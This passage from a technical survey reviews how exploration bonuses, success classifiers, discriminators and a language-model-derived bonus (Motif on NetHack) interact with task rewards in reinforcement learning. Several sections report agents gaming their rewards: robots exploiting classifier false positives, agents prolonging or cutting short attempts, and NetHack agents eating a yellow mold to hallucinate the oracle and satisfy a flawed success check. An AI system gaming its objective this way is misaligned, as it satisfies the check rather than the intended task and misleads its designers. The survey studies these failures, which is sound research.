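The comparison does not establish how much harm the bonuses necessarily do. The researchers tuned each method on Montezuma's Revenge and used the same settings for every game, but a bonus weight that suits a game with hardly any reward may be too large for an easy one. They also used only the basic RND bonus, without the separate treatment of returns, and trained for about a tenth as long as Burda and colleagues usually did. The results are most useful as a warning about tuning a bonus on one task and using it on others.

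Some of the apparent success of novelty bonuses also comes from how people design games. In the *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues trained agents with no task reward, and the agents still scored higher than a random player in at least 70% of 48 Atari games. In Breakout, hitting more bricks creates unfamiliar patterns, while losing brings back the familiar starting screen. The agents could do worse than random play in games where the score had little to do with exploration.

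### When the reward makes a bonus useless, harmful or necessary

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* tests how the effect of a bonus depends on the task reward and the agent's memory. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen combined two bonuses with six kinds of network, five with memory and one without. Both bonuses partly reset at the start of each attempt. E3B measures how much the current screen differs from earlier ones in the same attempt. NovelD rewards an increase in RND novelty from one screen to the next, but only the first time the agent visits the new screen in an attempt. Each main result is an average of ten training runs.

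The sequence-copying task is the only one in which no bonus weight changes the best policy. The agent watches ten symbols and must repeat them in reverse, and its first mistake ends the attempt. Suppose two agents get the same sequence, and one makes its first mistake after three correct symbols and the other after seven. Both see the same screens until the first agent fails, and the second then sees more. If the bonus is never negative and depends only on the screens so far, the second agent collects at least as much bonus. It also gets a higher task return, so a policy that copies the sequence perfectly is best for both rewards. In the version that gives the task reward only at the end, each further correct symbol also delays that reward, so the proof needs a discount factor above 0.9.

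The proof holds exactly for E3B, and for NovelD up to one extra bonus reward. It applies only to the best policies, but the bonuses also made no substantial difference in training, where they changed the measured success rate by at most eight percentage points.

The second task has a hidden path from a start to a visible goal. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, and the path stays the same for the rest of the attempt, so a good agent has to explore and remember. Malegaonkar and colleagues changed only the task reward and measured success. These are the results for RetNet, one of the networks with a large memory:

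| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| The same, minus 1/128 for each step off the path | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| Extra reward of 0.1 for each step of progress on the path | 75% | 61% | 78% |
| Tiny extra reward for revisiting tiles | 7% | 55% | 53% |

When the task reward already guided the agent along the path, adding the E3B bonus lowered RetNet's success rate by 14 points. Across the five networks with memory, average success fell from 49% to 39%. The bonus was still needed when the task rewarded the agent for revisiting tiles. That reward was as frequent as the one for progress but gave no useful information, so reward frequency is a poor guide to whether a bonus will help.

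The effect of E3B also depended on the network. When the only reward was at the goal, E3B raised the success rate of a GRU, an older type of network with a smaller memory, from 14% to 18%. It lowered the success rate of the network without memory from 6.2% to 0.2%, because that network could explore more of the grid but could not use what it found.

The penalty for stepping off the path does not change the best policy, because a perfect agent never incurs it. Yet without a bonus, no network reached the goal in 20 million steps. The agents learned to stay on known safe tiles until time ran out. Agents with a bonus reached the goal within the first 10,000 steps in the runs for which the paper reports this figure.

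NovelD's success in that setting is surprising because its weighted bonus averaged only 0.3 times the penalty, while E3B's averaged 2.6 times. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus can rescue learning without outweighing the penalty. The averages do not quite prove this, because NovelD gives a bonus only on first visits. If fewer than 30% of steps earn one, the average bonus on those steps is larger than the penalty. The result does show that a designer cannot tell whether a bonus will work by comparing its average size with the penalty.

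All these experiments used a bonus weight of 0.03, chosen from a search on the hidden-path task with E3B. These are the average success rates in that search:

| Bonus weight | GRU | RetNet | GatedDeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 17.5% | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| 0.01 | 12.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 0.03 | 13.3% | 47.5% | 29.2% |

The two networks that clearly benefited from the bonus did best with the largest weight, but the GRU did best with the smallest. Two networks reached about 22% success after five million steps at a weight of 0.03 but had no success at 0.1. That test used one training run for each network, so it suggests that success drops sharply but doesn't show at which weight. The averages in the table are over five or six combinations of other settings, not repeated runs of the same setting.

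The weight of 0.03 is meaningful only in this set-up, where the agent first divides the bonus by its running standard deviation. Earlier papers report weights from 0.000003 to 100 for the same two bonuses, with different tasks and scaling.

### Adjusting the weight during training

Since the best weight differs between games and may change during a single run, some methods let the task reward control it. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, start from a constraint. With J for expected task return, B for the expected bonus total and π₀ for the best policy for the task alone, their method EIPO looks for the policy π that

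maximises J(π) + βB(π), subject to J(π) = J(π₀)

If training could enforce this constraint, the bonus would never override the task, whatever the bonus's weight. It would only affect which policy training selects among those with the highest possible task return.

The difficulty is that nobody knows J(π₀) during training. EIPO therefore trains two policies, a mixed policy that learns from both rewards and a task-only policy that stands in for π₀. It gives the mixed policy the reward

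(1 + α) · r_task + β · r_bonus

where α is never negative. Dividing by 1 + α shows that the effective bonus weight is β/(1 + α), so raising α from 0 to 4 cuts the influence of the bonus to a fifth. The method changes α with the rule

new α = α − η · [J(mixed policy) − J(task-only policy)]

where η is a step size. Suppose the mixed policy earns 0.6, the task-only policy earns 1, and η is 0.5. Then α rises by 0.2, which reduces the influence of the bonus. If the mixed policy earns more, α falls and the bonus regains influence.

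EIPO alternates which policy plays and uses that policy's attempts to estimate how well the other would do. This avoids the need for fresh attempts from both policies at every update, which measuring both returns directly would require. The estimate is reliable only while the two policies behave similarly, so EIPO limits how far apart an update can push them. It changes α only at the end of the mixed policy's learning turn.

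In a small test, the agent could earn a task reward at the top of a grid, while objects at the bottom changed position in every attempt and so remained novel. Agents with the ordinary RND bonus were distracted by the objects and did worse than agents with no bonus. EIPO agents did slightly better than those with no bonus. EIPO's α fell for about the first half million steps, while the agent was searching, and rose after about a million steps, once it had found the task reward.

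Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs each. They measured the probability that one method scores higher than another across games, regardless of the margin. Against agents trained on the score alone, this probability was 0.49 for RND (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52) and 0.65 for EIPO (0.62 to 0.67). The RND bonus had large effects in some games that the overall figure does not show. It helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge and hurt in James Bond.

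EIPO kept RND's gains on difficult games. In the games where RND beat the score-only agent, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than RND's, but the confidence intervals were too wide to conclude much from the difference.

Searching for the best fixed weight in each game did not remove EIPO's advantage. No single weight worked consistently across a selection of games, and a bonus about as large as the task reward substantially improved RND in James Bond but made it worse in Yars' Revenge. EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of beating a version of RND whose weight fell on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, which is consistent with such a schedule, but in some, including Carnival, it fell and the agent explored more towards the end. This may partly explain why fading the bonus to zero did so badly in the earlier tests on Montezuma's Revenge.

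The constraint protects only as much task return as the task-only policy has learned to achieve. If neither policy has found any reward, their returns are equal and α does not change. If the task-only policy is stuck at a mediocre score, a mixed policy can satisfy the constraint by matching that score. Chen and colleagues also found less consistent gains when they replaced RND with a prediction-error bonus and kept the same starting α and step size, so EIPO reduces the need for tuning but does not eliminate it.

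*Constrained Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses constrained optimisation for the same purpose in simulated robot tasks. The method adjusts the bonus weight during training so that the bonus distracts the agent less from a task reward that is available from the start.

### Training the bonus to raise the task return

EIPO changes the weight on the bonus but not the bonus itself. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, train the bonus network to produce whatever reward helps the agent earn more task return. In an inner loop, the agent updates its policy using the task reward plus the network's bonus. An outer loop then calculates how a small change in the bonus network would have altered that update and, through it, the task return. It adjusts the network to increase that return.

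Suppose the policy is a single number θ, which starts at 0, and the task return is −(θ − 1)², so the best value of θ is 1. If the bonus network has one parameter w and the inner loop moves θ by 0.1w, then the task return after the update is −(0.1w − 1)². At w = 0, raising w by a small amount increases this return by about 0.2 times that amount, so the outer loop raises w. The outer loop adjusts the bonus only according to whether learning from it leads to more task reward, so the bonus doesn't have to measure novelty or any other recognizable quantity.

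Agents with the learned bonus did better than agents with only the task reward in most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks that Zheng and colleagues tried. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues extended the outer loop to an agent's whole lifetime of many attempts. In small test environments, the learned rewards encouraged agents to explore first and then use what they had found. The rewards also helped agents that used different learning algorithms, and agents in environments where actions had different effects.

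Adjusting the bonus in an outer loop reduces the conflict between bonus and task, because the outer loop changes a bonus that lowers task return. But the outer loop learns from task reward, so if no attempt ever succeeds, it cannot distinguish a useful bonus from a useless one.

Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, keep the two loops but use fixed bonuses to search for the missing task reward. Their method, IRPO, makes several copies of a base policy and gives each a different bonus. In the experiments, each copy makes five updates on its bonus alone, which takes it to parts of the environment the base policy would rarely reach. IRPO then measures each copy's task return and works backwards through the five updates to find how to change the base policy so that the copies would get a higher task return.

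Copies with higher task returns get more weight. If two copies earn 0.5 and 0.2, their weights are in the ratio e^(0.5/τ) to e^(0.2/τ), where τ is a setting between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.1, the better copy gets about 95% of the weight. The method never adds a bonus to the task reward, so there is no β to tune. Cho and Tran argue that this avoids a problem with the usual sum of reward and bonus, where a large or changing bonus can keep the agent from recognising that it has completed the task.

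The bonus still affects the result, because the finished agent uses the best copy rather than the base policy. Cho and Tran illustrate this with a policy described by two numbers. The task return is highest at (0, 0) and the bonus total is highest at (0, −2), so every bonus update pulls the policy downwards. IRPO moves the base policy above (0, 0) so that the bonus updates bring the copy down to that point. If each update closes a tenth of the distance to (0, −2), the base policy has to start at about (0, 1.39) for five updates to end at (0, 0).

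Cho and Tran report that IRPO learned faster and performed better than the methods they compared it with, in both grid-like and continuous environments with sparse rewards. Those methods included a successor to RND and agents that learn separate exploration skills in advance. IRPO reached the best possible return in the grid-like environments and came close to it in the continuous ones.

The method can find the best policy for the task only if the bonus updates lead to it from some starting point. Adding more bonuses makes this more likely, but each bonus needs its own attempts at the task. Using fewer updates also helps because the copies stay closer to the base policy, but they explore less. If no copy finds any task reward, the base policy has nothing to learn from.

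## Experiments with success classifiers and discriminators

Success classifiers and discriminators learn from examples of what the designer wants, such as photographs of a mug on a coaster or recordings of a person walking. A high score from one of these networks usually indicates real progress, unlike a high novelty score. Problems arise when the score is wrong, or when the formula that converts it into a reward creates a separate incentive.

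In most of the robot experiments, the classifier or discriminator supplies the only reward. Because no separate task reward can offset a wrong score, these experiments show clearly how such scores fail, but they cannot show a bonus overriding a task reward. The main exceptions are experiments on movement style, which add a discriminator's reward to a task reward.

### How a probability becomes a reward

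Let p be the probability, according to a success classifier, that a state shows the task completed. For a discriminator, p is the probability that the behaviour came from the reference examples, and the literature usually writes it as D. These are the rewards that four common formulas give:

| p | log p | −log(1 − p) | Log-odds | Cut-off at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | −4.60 | 0 |
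| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.11 | −2.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.61 | 4.60 | 1 |

The formula log p separates poor states from very poor ones. Moving from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the reward by 2.3, while moving from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it by only 0.1. This can guide an agent that is still far from success, if p rises smoothly along the way. The formula −log(1 − p) hardly distinguishes between poor states, but it grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a small error in a high score can produce a large reward. With a cut-off of 0.85, the agent gets no guidance below that score and gains nothing by raising it from 0.86 to 0.99, but a false positive still earns the full reward.

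The formulas also differ in sign, because log p is never positive and −log(1 − p) is never negative. The difference would not matter if every attempt lasted the same number of steps, because adding a constant to every step's reward would then raise every policy's return by the same amount.

### Rewards that shorten or prolong an attempt

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert, and its only reward comes from a discriminator that learns to tell the two apart. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that the usual reward formulas favour long or short attempts regardless of what the expert does. Standard training gives the agent a reward of 0 after an attempt ends, so the agent has an incentive to prolong the attempt if the reward at every step is positive, and to end it early if the reward at every step is negative.

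Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. From state 1 the agent can move to state 2, and from state 2 it can move to the goal or back to state 1. The expert goes from 1 to 2 to the goal. Suppose the agent makes one extra loop and goes 1, 2, 1, 2, goal. Moves from 1 to 2 make up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so a fully trained discriminator gives them a D of 0.5. Moves to the goal make up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so their D is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. The move back to state 1 has a D of 0 because the expert never makes it.

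Under −log(1 − D), these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, and the route with the loop has 2.44. The agent therefore earns more by taking the loop than by copying the expert. The expert's route has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73.

The formula log D has the opposite problem in tasks where the expert keeps going. Suppose an expert robot never falls and a fall ends the attempt. A perfect imitation gets a D of 0.5 and so a reward of −0.69 on every step, for a discounted total of about −69. A robot that falls on its first step with a D of 0.01 gets a total of just −4.6. Log-odds rewards can be positive or negative, but most are negative early in training because the discriminator easily distinguishes the untrained agent from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to finish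 early instead of imitating the expert.

The sign of the reward alone can produce what looks like successful imitation. In one test, Kostrikov and colleagues used a discriminator that always output 0.5, so a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper received a reward of 0.69 on every step whatever it did. It still reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations and beat a policy trained directly to copy the expert's actions. The same reward formula failed completely on a simulated arm that had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations.

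They fix this by having the discriminator also score the time after an episode ends. They add an artificial final state to both the demonstrations and the agent's attempts, and the agent's return includes the discriminator's reward for remaining in that state. If the expert finishes quickly, the final state is common in the demonstrations, so reaching it earns a good reward. The reward is poor if the expert never falls, because the final state then appears only in the agent's attempts. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

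The bias also affects a classifier that supplies one of two rewards. Suppose a classifier gives every state a probability of 0.5, so it carries no information. If a designer adds β times −log(1 − p) to a task reward, the agent still receives a bonus of 0.69β on every step, or about 69β in total at γ = 0.99. If the agent could instead end the attempt at once for a task reward of 1, staying would be the better choice once β exceeded about 0.015. The same kind of repeated reward kept an agent beside a misclassified object. With log p, the bonus would be negative on every step, which would encourage the agent to end the attempt quickly, even by failing.

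### States that fool the classifier

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* used success classifiers as the only reward for a real robot arm that learned from camera images. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and slide a book into a gap on a shelf. The success rate was 0% on all three tasks when the classifier was trained only once, before the robot began to learn. The paper attributes such failures to false positives in states unlike the training images.

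One remedy is to keep training the classifier on the policy's own experience as the policy changes. VICE, which Justin Fu and four colleagues introduced in 2018, adds every state the robot visits to the classifier's training set as an example of failure. Suppose the robot discovers that holding the mug close to the camera gets a score of 0.95. After a few hundred repetitions, the training set contains hundreds of such images labelled as failures and none labelled as successes. The score falls, and the policy no longer benefits from the trick. This makes the classifier a kind of discriminator, and *SERL* offers the method as an alternative to a fixed classifier.

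Once the robot starts to succeed, VICE also labels real successes as failures. If a state is equally common among the success examples and the visited states, the classifier gives it a probability of 0.5. A real success therefore loses part of its score, while a false positive that never appears among the success examples loses nearly all of it. The full method accounts for how likely the policy was to choose its action, and in theory its reward still converges to the logarithm of the true success probability.

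Another remedy is to have a person label some states as successes or failures. At fixed intervals, the robot's software picks the highest-scoring state since the last request for a label. Asking about the examples on which the classifier is least certain, a common alternative, worked poorly here. The policy is trained to reach high scores, so the errors that matter are failures with high scores, and labeling examples with middling scores rarely uncovers them.

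The experiments compared both remedies, separately and together. Each task had 80 example images of success. The person answered 25 questions about the mug, 50 about the cloth and 75 about the book, while the robot trained for between one and a half and four hours per task. These are the success rates over ten trials:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
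|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Questions help VICE by supplying new examples of success. A classifier trained on only 80 images can learn to accept those images but reject a mug that sits slightly differently. When the person answers yes, the new image is added to the success examples. A no has no effect in the combined method, because VICE already counts the state as a failure. Ten trials are too few to measure success rates precisely, but the combination also did better in simulated versions with five training runs per method. On a door-opening task, it succeeded almost every time in all five runs, while the fixed classifier failed in nearly all its runs.

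The cloth task also shows why designers accept the risks of a learned reward. With a hand-written reward for moving the gripper closer to its final position, the robot learned to move there in a straight line, which left the cloth off the box. The reward contained no information about the cloth. Such a reward can work for rigid objects. *SERL* uses the gripper's position to reward the insertion of a circuit-board component, on the assumption that the gripper holds the part firmly.

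### Classifiers that give no direction

Treating every visited state as a failure can remove the classifier's guidance along with its false positives. If the classifier perfectly separates the success examples from the states the agent has visited, all of those states may score close to zero, and the agent cannot tell which are closer to success.

*MURAL*, which uses a classifier as the only reward, illustrates this with a maze. The agent starts in one corner, and the success examples are in the opposite corner. A fully trained classifier's boundary can fall anywhere between them, with an almost flat score on the agent's side. Common ways of making a classifier less confident, such as stopping its training early, produced misleading peaks in the score elsewhere in the maze.

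To score a state, *MURAL* in principle trains the classifier twice more. One copy sees the state with the label "success", and the other sees it with the label "failure". Let p₁ be the probability of success according to the first copy and p₀ the probability of failure according to the second. The reward is

r = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀)

If the state is unlike anything in the training set, each copy can easily fit its label, so both probabilities might be 0.95, giving a reward of 0.5. If the agent has visited the state many times without success, the first copy cannot fit its label without contradicting those examples. The probabilities might then be 0.03 and 0.97, giving a reward of 0.03.

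For a classifier that treats every state separately, this works out exactly. If a state appears G times among the success examples and N times among the visited states, the reward is

(G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

A state that is not a success example therefore scores 0.5 before the first visit, 0.1 after 8 visits and 0.01 after 98. The score behaves like a novelty bonus based on visit counts. A neural network also gives similar scores to similar states, so among unvisited states, those that resemble a success example score higher. This steers exploration toward success.

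Training two extra classifiers for every state would take far too long. *MURAL* instead trains one network that a single update can turn into a close approximation of either classifier for any state. In seven simulated tasks, including two mazes, three tasks for a robot arm and one for a robot hand, agents with MURAL's reward generally learned faster than agents with VICE and often performed better at the end of training. Each learning curve averages five training runs. In one comparison, VICE's reward favoured states whose x and y coordinates were close to those of the success examples, and the agent got stuck. The agent with MURAL's reward explored a much larger share of the possible states.

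*MURAL* also tested adding a novelty bonus from random network distillation to VICE's reward on the robot-arm tasks. Agents with this combined reward did worse than agents with the new classifier. In another test, the researchers removed the success examples from the new classifier, so that its score reflected only novelty, and added that score to an ordinary classifier's reward. This also performed poorly. Encouraging exploration was therefore not enough, and the agents benefited from a single score that combined novelty with resemblance to success.

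A much simpler way to smooth the scores is to blend training images. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image would get a label of 0.7. Blending helped greatly with opening the door and lifting a ball in simulation but slightly hurt performance on pushing the mug.

### A fixed classifier in a 2026 assembly robot

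Johannsmeier and Narang use a fixed classifier as the only reward, but prepare it for the errors the robot is likely to exploit. They train one classifier for each of four assembly tasks and freeze it before training the policy. Each training set contains about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure. The failures deliberately include near misses, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted, crooked or touching the wrong slot.

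With the cut-off at 0.85, a near miss usually earns no reward, but the robot also gets no graded signal. People guide it instead. They provide 20 demonstrations per task at the start, and an operator takes over during training whenever the robot loses alignment or behaves unsafely. The learning algorithm draws half of each training batch from these demonstrations and corrections.

The finished policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of 100 trials per task. The memory-module result averages five training runs, while the other three tasks had one run each. The experiments compared controllers and ways of guiding the arm but used the same kind of classifier in every version, so they do not show how much the near misses contributed. The setting also limits opportunities to exploit the classifier, because the robot already holds the part when an attempt begins and its starting position varies by only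 about two centimetres in each horizontal direction. A robot with more freedom could reach many more states that the training images do not cover.

### Noise from a discriminator that is still learning

A discriminator that must recognise the current policy's behaviour cannot be frozen, so it has to train alongside the policy. At first, the untrained discriminator gives a noisy reward, which slows the policy's learning, and the untrained policy produces behaviour from which the discriminator can learn little.

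The reward formula can make the noise worse. In the skill-learning method of Eysenbach and colleagues, the discriminator is the only source of reward, and with ten equally likely skills the reward is log q − log 0.1. Suppose the agent's behaviour reveals nothing about its skill, so q should be 0.1, but an undertrained discriminator outputs 0.02 half the time and 0.18 the other half. The reward is then either −1.61 or 0.59. The gap of 2.2 is almost as large as the reward of 2.3 for a skill the discriminator recognises with certainty. Although the errors in q average out to zero, the agent receives an average penalty of about 0.5.

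A linear reward, q − 0.1, is much less sensitive to these errors. The same errors make it alternate between −0.08 and 0.08, while the reward is 0.9 when recognition is certain (q = 1). Setting negative values to zero halves the gap between the two alternating values, to 0.08. In experiments on a range of tasks, a clipped linear reward made training more stable, learning faster and final performance better. However, where the agent can end an attempt, a reward clipped at zero again favours longer attempts.

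Peng and colleagues made two changes to the discriminator's training to reduce instability. They added a penalty when its output changed steeply around the recorded motions, which made the policy less likely to overshoot them. They also trained the discriminator on stored behaviour from earlier policies, so that it did not adapt only to the latest attempts. The penalty was the most important of all the components they tested. Without it, performance fluctuated widely and the finished characters moved with visible flaws.

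### Adding a style reward to a task reward

In the main experiments by Peng and colleagues, the discriminator supplies one of two rewards, each with a weight of 0.5, but their balance in practice depends on the recordings. In one task, a simulated human character has to move in a given direction at a target speed between 1 and 5 metres per second. These are the average task returns over three training runs, as a share of the maximum possible:

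| Recordings used for style | Task return |
|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 0.90 |
| Running only | 0.63 |
| Walking only | 0.46 |

Characters trained with only walking recordings never ran, even when the target speed required it, and those trained with only running recordings could not match the slow speeds. The style reward therefore overrode part of the task, although the weight was the same as in the successful version.

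The formula for the style reward suggests why. A character earns a style reward of 0.75 when the discriminator cannot tell its walking from the recordings. If it starts to run and the discriminator confidently rejects the motion, the style reward falls to 0. With equal weights, running then increases the total reward only if it raises the task reward by more than 0.75 per step. Adding running clips removes the conflict, because the character can reach high speeds without losing style reward. The experiment does not show that walking maximizes the total reward, since training might have missed a better policy.

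With suitable recordings, characters trained on both the task and style rewards performed about as well on several tasks as characters trained on the task reward alone, and they moved far more naturally. Some styles inevitably make the task harder. When the character had to dribble a ball to a target, its task return was 0.78 with ordinary walking and running and 0.60 with a zombie's shuffle. A designer who asks for a zombie has presumably accepted worse task performance, so the lower return does not mean that the style reward failed.

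Peng and colleagues also trained characters on the style reward alone, with a single clip to copy. The characters learned cartwheels, backflips and many other movements, but when the clip showed a front flip, the character shuffled forwards to avoid falling. This fits the bias towards long attempts. The style reward is never negative, and a fall normally ends the attempt, so a poor imitation that stays upright can earn more than a good one that often fails.

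### Style as a secondary objective

A designer who cannot obtain recordings suited to the task can protect the task directly. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, treat style as something to improve only while task performance stays high. Their method, ConsMimic, looks for the policy π that

maximises V_style(π), subject to V_task(π) ≥ α · V*

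where V_style and V_task are the expected returns from the two rewards, V* is the best task return so far, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The policy first trains on the task alone to provide a starting value for V*, which rises whenever the policy later does better. If V* is 0.8 and α is 0.9, the policy has to keep a task return of at least 0.72.

To enforce this, the method calculates a separate advantage for each reward, normalises both, and combines them as

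advantage = σ(λ) · task advantage + (1 − σ(λ)) · style advantage

where σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)). When the task return is below the required level, λ rises and the task gets more weight. When the return is above it, λ falls. At λ = 0 the two advantages have equal weights, and at λ = 2 the task has 88% of the weight. Since λ cannot be negative, the task never has less than half. The normalisation keeps a style reward from dominating merely because it varies more. EIPO, the method that adjusted a novelty bonus in Atari games, uses a similar constraint but compares the policy with a second one trained on the task alone.

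Wen and colleagues tested ConsMimic with demonstrations that did not fit the tasks. A four-legged robot had to move sideways with demonstrations of mostly forward trotting, and a humanoid had to cross stairs and stepping stones with demonstrations of motion on flat ground only. They compared ConsMimic with training on the task alone and with fixed style shares of 20% and 50%, running each version five times in simulation. With a 50% share, the humanoid imitated the demonstrations well but failed on the stairs and stepping stones. ConsMimic achieved task rewards close to those from training on the task alone, and it imitated the demonstrations better than any other version that could do the tasks.

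The value of α determines how much task performance the designer will give up for style. Wen and colleagues varied it for a robot arm whose demonstrations followed a wavy path to the target. They computed the style reward with a formula based on distance from the demonstrated path, not with a discriminator. At α = 1, the task overrode the style reward and the arm ignored the demonstrations. At 0.9 the arm adopted some of the wavy motion, and at 0.8 it followed the demonstrated path fully. A designer may find α easier to choose than β, because α sets the acceptable loss in task performance. But the constraint gives priority to the task, so it suits a style requirement that the designer is willing to relax. If the style requirement matters more than the task, the designer would have to reverse the roles and set a minimum for the style return.

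Even when the task is protected, the discriminator can still measure style incorrectly. When demonstrations fitted the task poorly, policies tended to repeat only one part of the walking cycle. A discriminator that scores each short transition separately can reward this, since every transition may look like part of a normal stride. Wen and colleagues added mirror images of all the movements to the discriminator's training data and averaged its scores for each transition and its mirror image. On stairs, this raised a measure of the humanoid's left-right symmetry from 0.74 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect symmetry.

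They also transferred a policy from simulation to a real four-legged robot, which walked back and forth at 2 metres per second. Compared with a policy trained on the task alone, the ConsMimic policy used an average of 14.5% less mechanical energy (1,143 ± 450 joules against 1,337 ± 515), and each foot stayed in the air for 0.37 seconds per step instead of 0.28. The energy saving is uncertain because the measurements varied widely. The task reward already contained hand-written terms that penalised power use and rewarded longer steps, so the longer steps suggest that the policy learned something about gait from the demonstrations that those terms, at their chosen weights, had not produced.

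## Experiments in which a language or vision model supplies the bonus

The networks in the robot experiments learned what success or good style looks like from examples that researchers collected for each task. A language model has already learned a lot from text about games, and a vision-language model can compare a picture with a written instruction. A bonus from such a model can therefore reflect knowledge that neither the task reward nor the designer supplied.

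### How Motif builds its bonus

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every attempt. The player explores, fights monsters and collects items. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game displays a short message, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens."

The 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 compared 500,000 pairs of messages gathered from agents that had trained on the game score. The model was prompted to describe the goal of NetHack, analyse both messages and pick the one that suggested more progress, or neither. The prompt also included a hint to favour killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs. Llama 2 did not control the agent or receive its actions as input.

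A small network then learned to reproduce these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, using only the text of the message. Klissarov and colleagues rescaled the network's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and set every score below the median to zero. They then divided each remaining score by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the attempt. A message with a score of 2 gives a bonus of 2 the first time, 0.25 the second time and about 0.07 the third. All the repeats together add at most about 20% to the first bonus.

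Without this division, agents can collect the same bonus forever. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division, agents fell into endless loops. The bonus encouraged them to seek armour and weapons, but the task gave them no action for using either.

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) describes a later NetHack method. In some versions, a language model labels each message separately instead of comparing messages in pairs, and it gives the favourable label only to extremely helpful messages.

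### A bonus that beat the score

Agents trained on Motif's bonus alone ended with a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, averaged over ten training runs. Agents trained on the sum of the bonus and the score scored highest. Novelty bonuses, including random network distillation, barely improved on training with the score alone. A bonus of 1 for every message was not competitive with Motif either, so the gain depended on which messages Llama 2 preferred.

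The agents also played differently. Those trained on the score rushed downstairs, where they found points and gold but also monsters too strong for them. Those trained on the bonus killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on both used these fighting skills to go deeper and collect more gold, but died sooner. Score-trained agents killed their own pet in 99% of attempts, because doing so earns points and stops the pet from taking later kills. Bonus-trained agents did so in 33% of attempts, though this rate varied widely between runs.

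Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the bonus works partly because it rewards events that usually lead to something good, such as opening a door. They compare it to an estimate of a state's value. In Marklund and colleagues' model, a bonus of that kind kept the agent at an intermediate step. Dividing the bonus by the cube of the count leaves the agent little to gain by staying at such a step, which may be why Motif could reward opening doors without causing the same problem.

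The balance between the rewards still mattered. With the bonus weight at 0.1, agents scored best when the task weight was also about 0.1. At larger task weights, the task reward overrode the bonus, and scores fell until the agents did no better than those trained on the score alone.

Changing the prompt can also change which behavior the bonus rewards. Compared with a prompt without hints, asking Llama 2 to prefer gold led agents to collect 106% more of it, and asking it to prefer combat led to 150% more kills. Asking it to prefer going down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%. The combat prompt also raised the ranking of the message "You miss the newt," so agents could earn a bonus for failed attacks.

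### Hallucinating the oracle

In the oracle task, the agent earns a reward of 50 for getting next to the oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon, and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone learned nothing useful, and agents trained on the bonus alone never found the oracle. Agents trained on the sum of the two succeeded about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

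But the successful agents almost never went past the first level. They survived for thousands of steps until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse makes the player hallucinate, then killed and ate it. A hallucinating player sees monsters as random characters from elsewhere in the game, so the agents stayed beside a monster, without attacking, until it looked like the oracle. This counted as success because the hand-written check tests only whether the oracle's symbol is next to the agent's.

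Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards lead to acceptable behaviour separately but to unacceptable behaviour when added. D'Oro explains in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* that the bonus gave the agent general abilities, which gave it more ways to exploit the task reward.

At the weights in the paper, success at the task was worth 10 × 50 = 500 and a new message with a score of 2 was worth 0.2, so the bonus did not override the task by outweighing its reward. The agents were earning the task reward as the check defined it. Unlike the false positives of a success classifier, this error was in a rule that a person had written, and the learned bonus helped the agents reach it.

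The bonus may also have encouraged part of the trick directly. Two of its highest-ranked messages offered the player a corpse to eat. An agent that habitually eats corpses will eventually eat a yellow mold, and a reward of 500 for what follows would strengthen the habit. The experiments do not separate this explanation from a general gain in ability.

The term *misalignment by composition* also makes the task reward look safer than it was. Agents trained on that reward alone behaved acceptably only because they failed to learn anything. A more capable agent might find the same trick without any bonus, since the flaw is in the task reward. Adding a bonus can therefore expose a flaw that weaker agents never found, and testing each reward separately would not have revealed this one.

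### Rewording the prompt and closing the loophole

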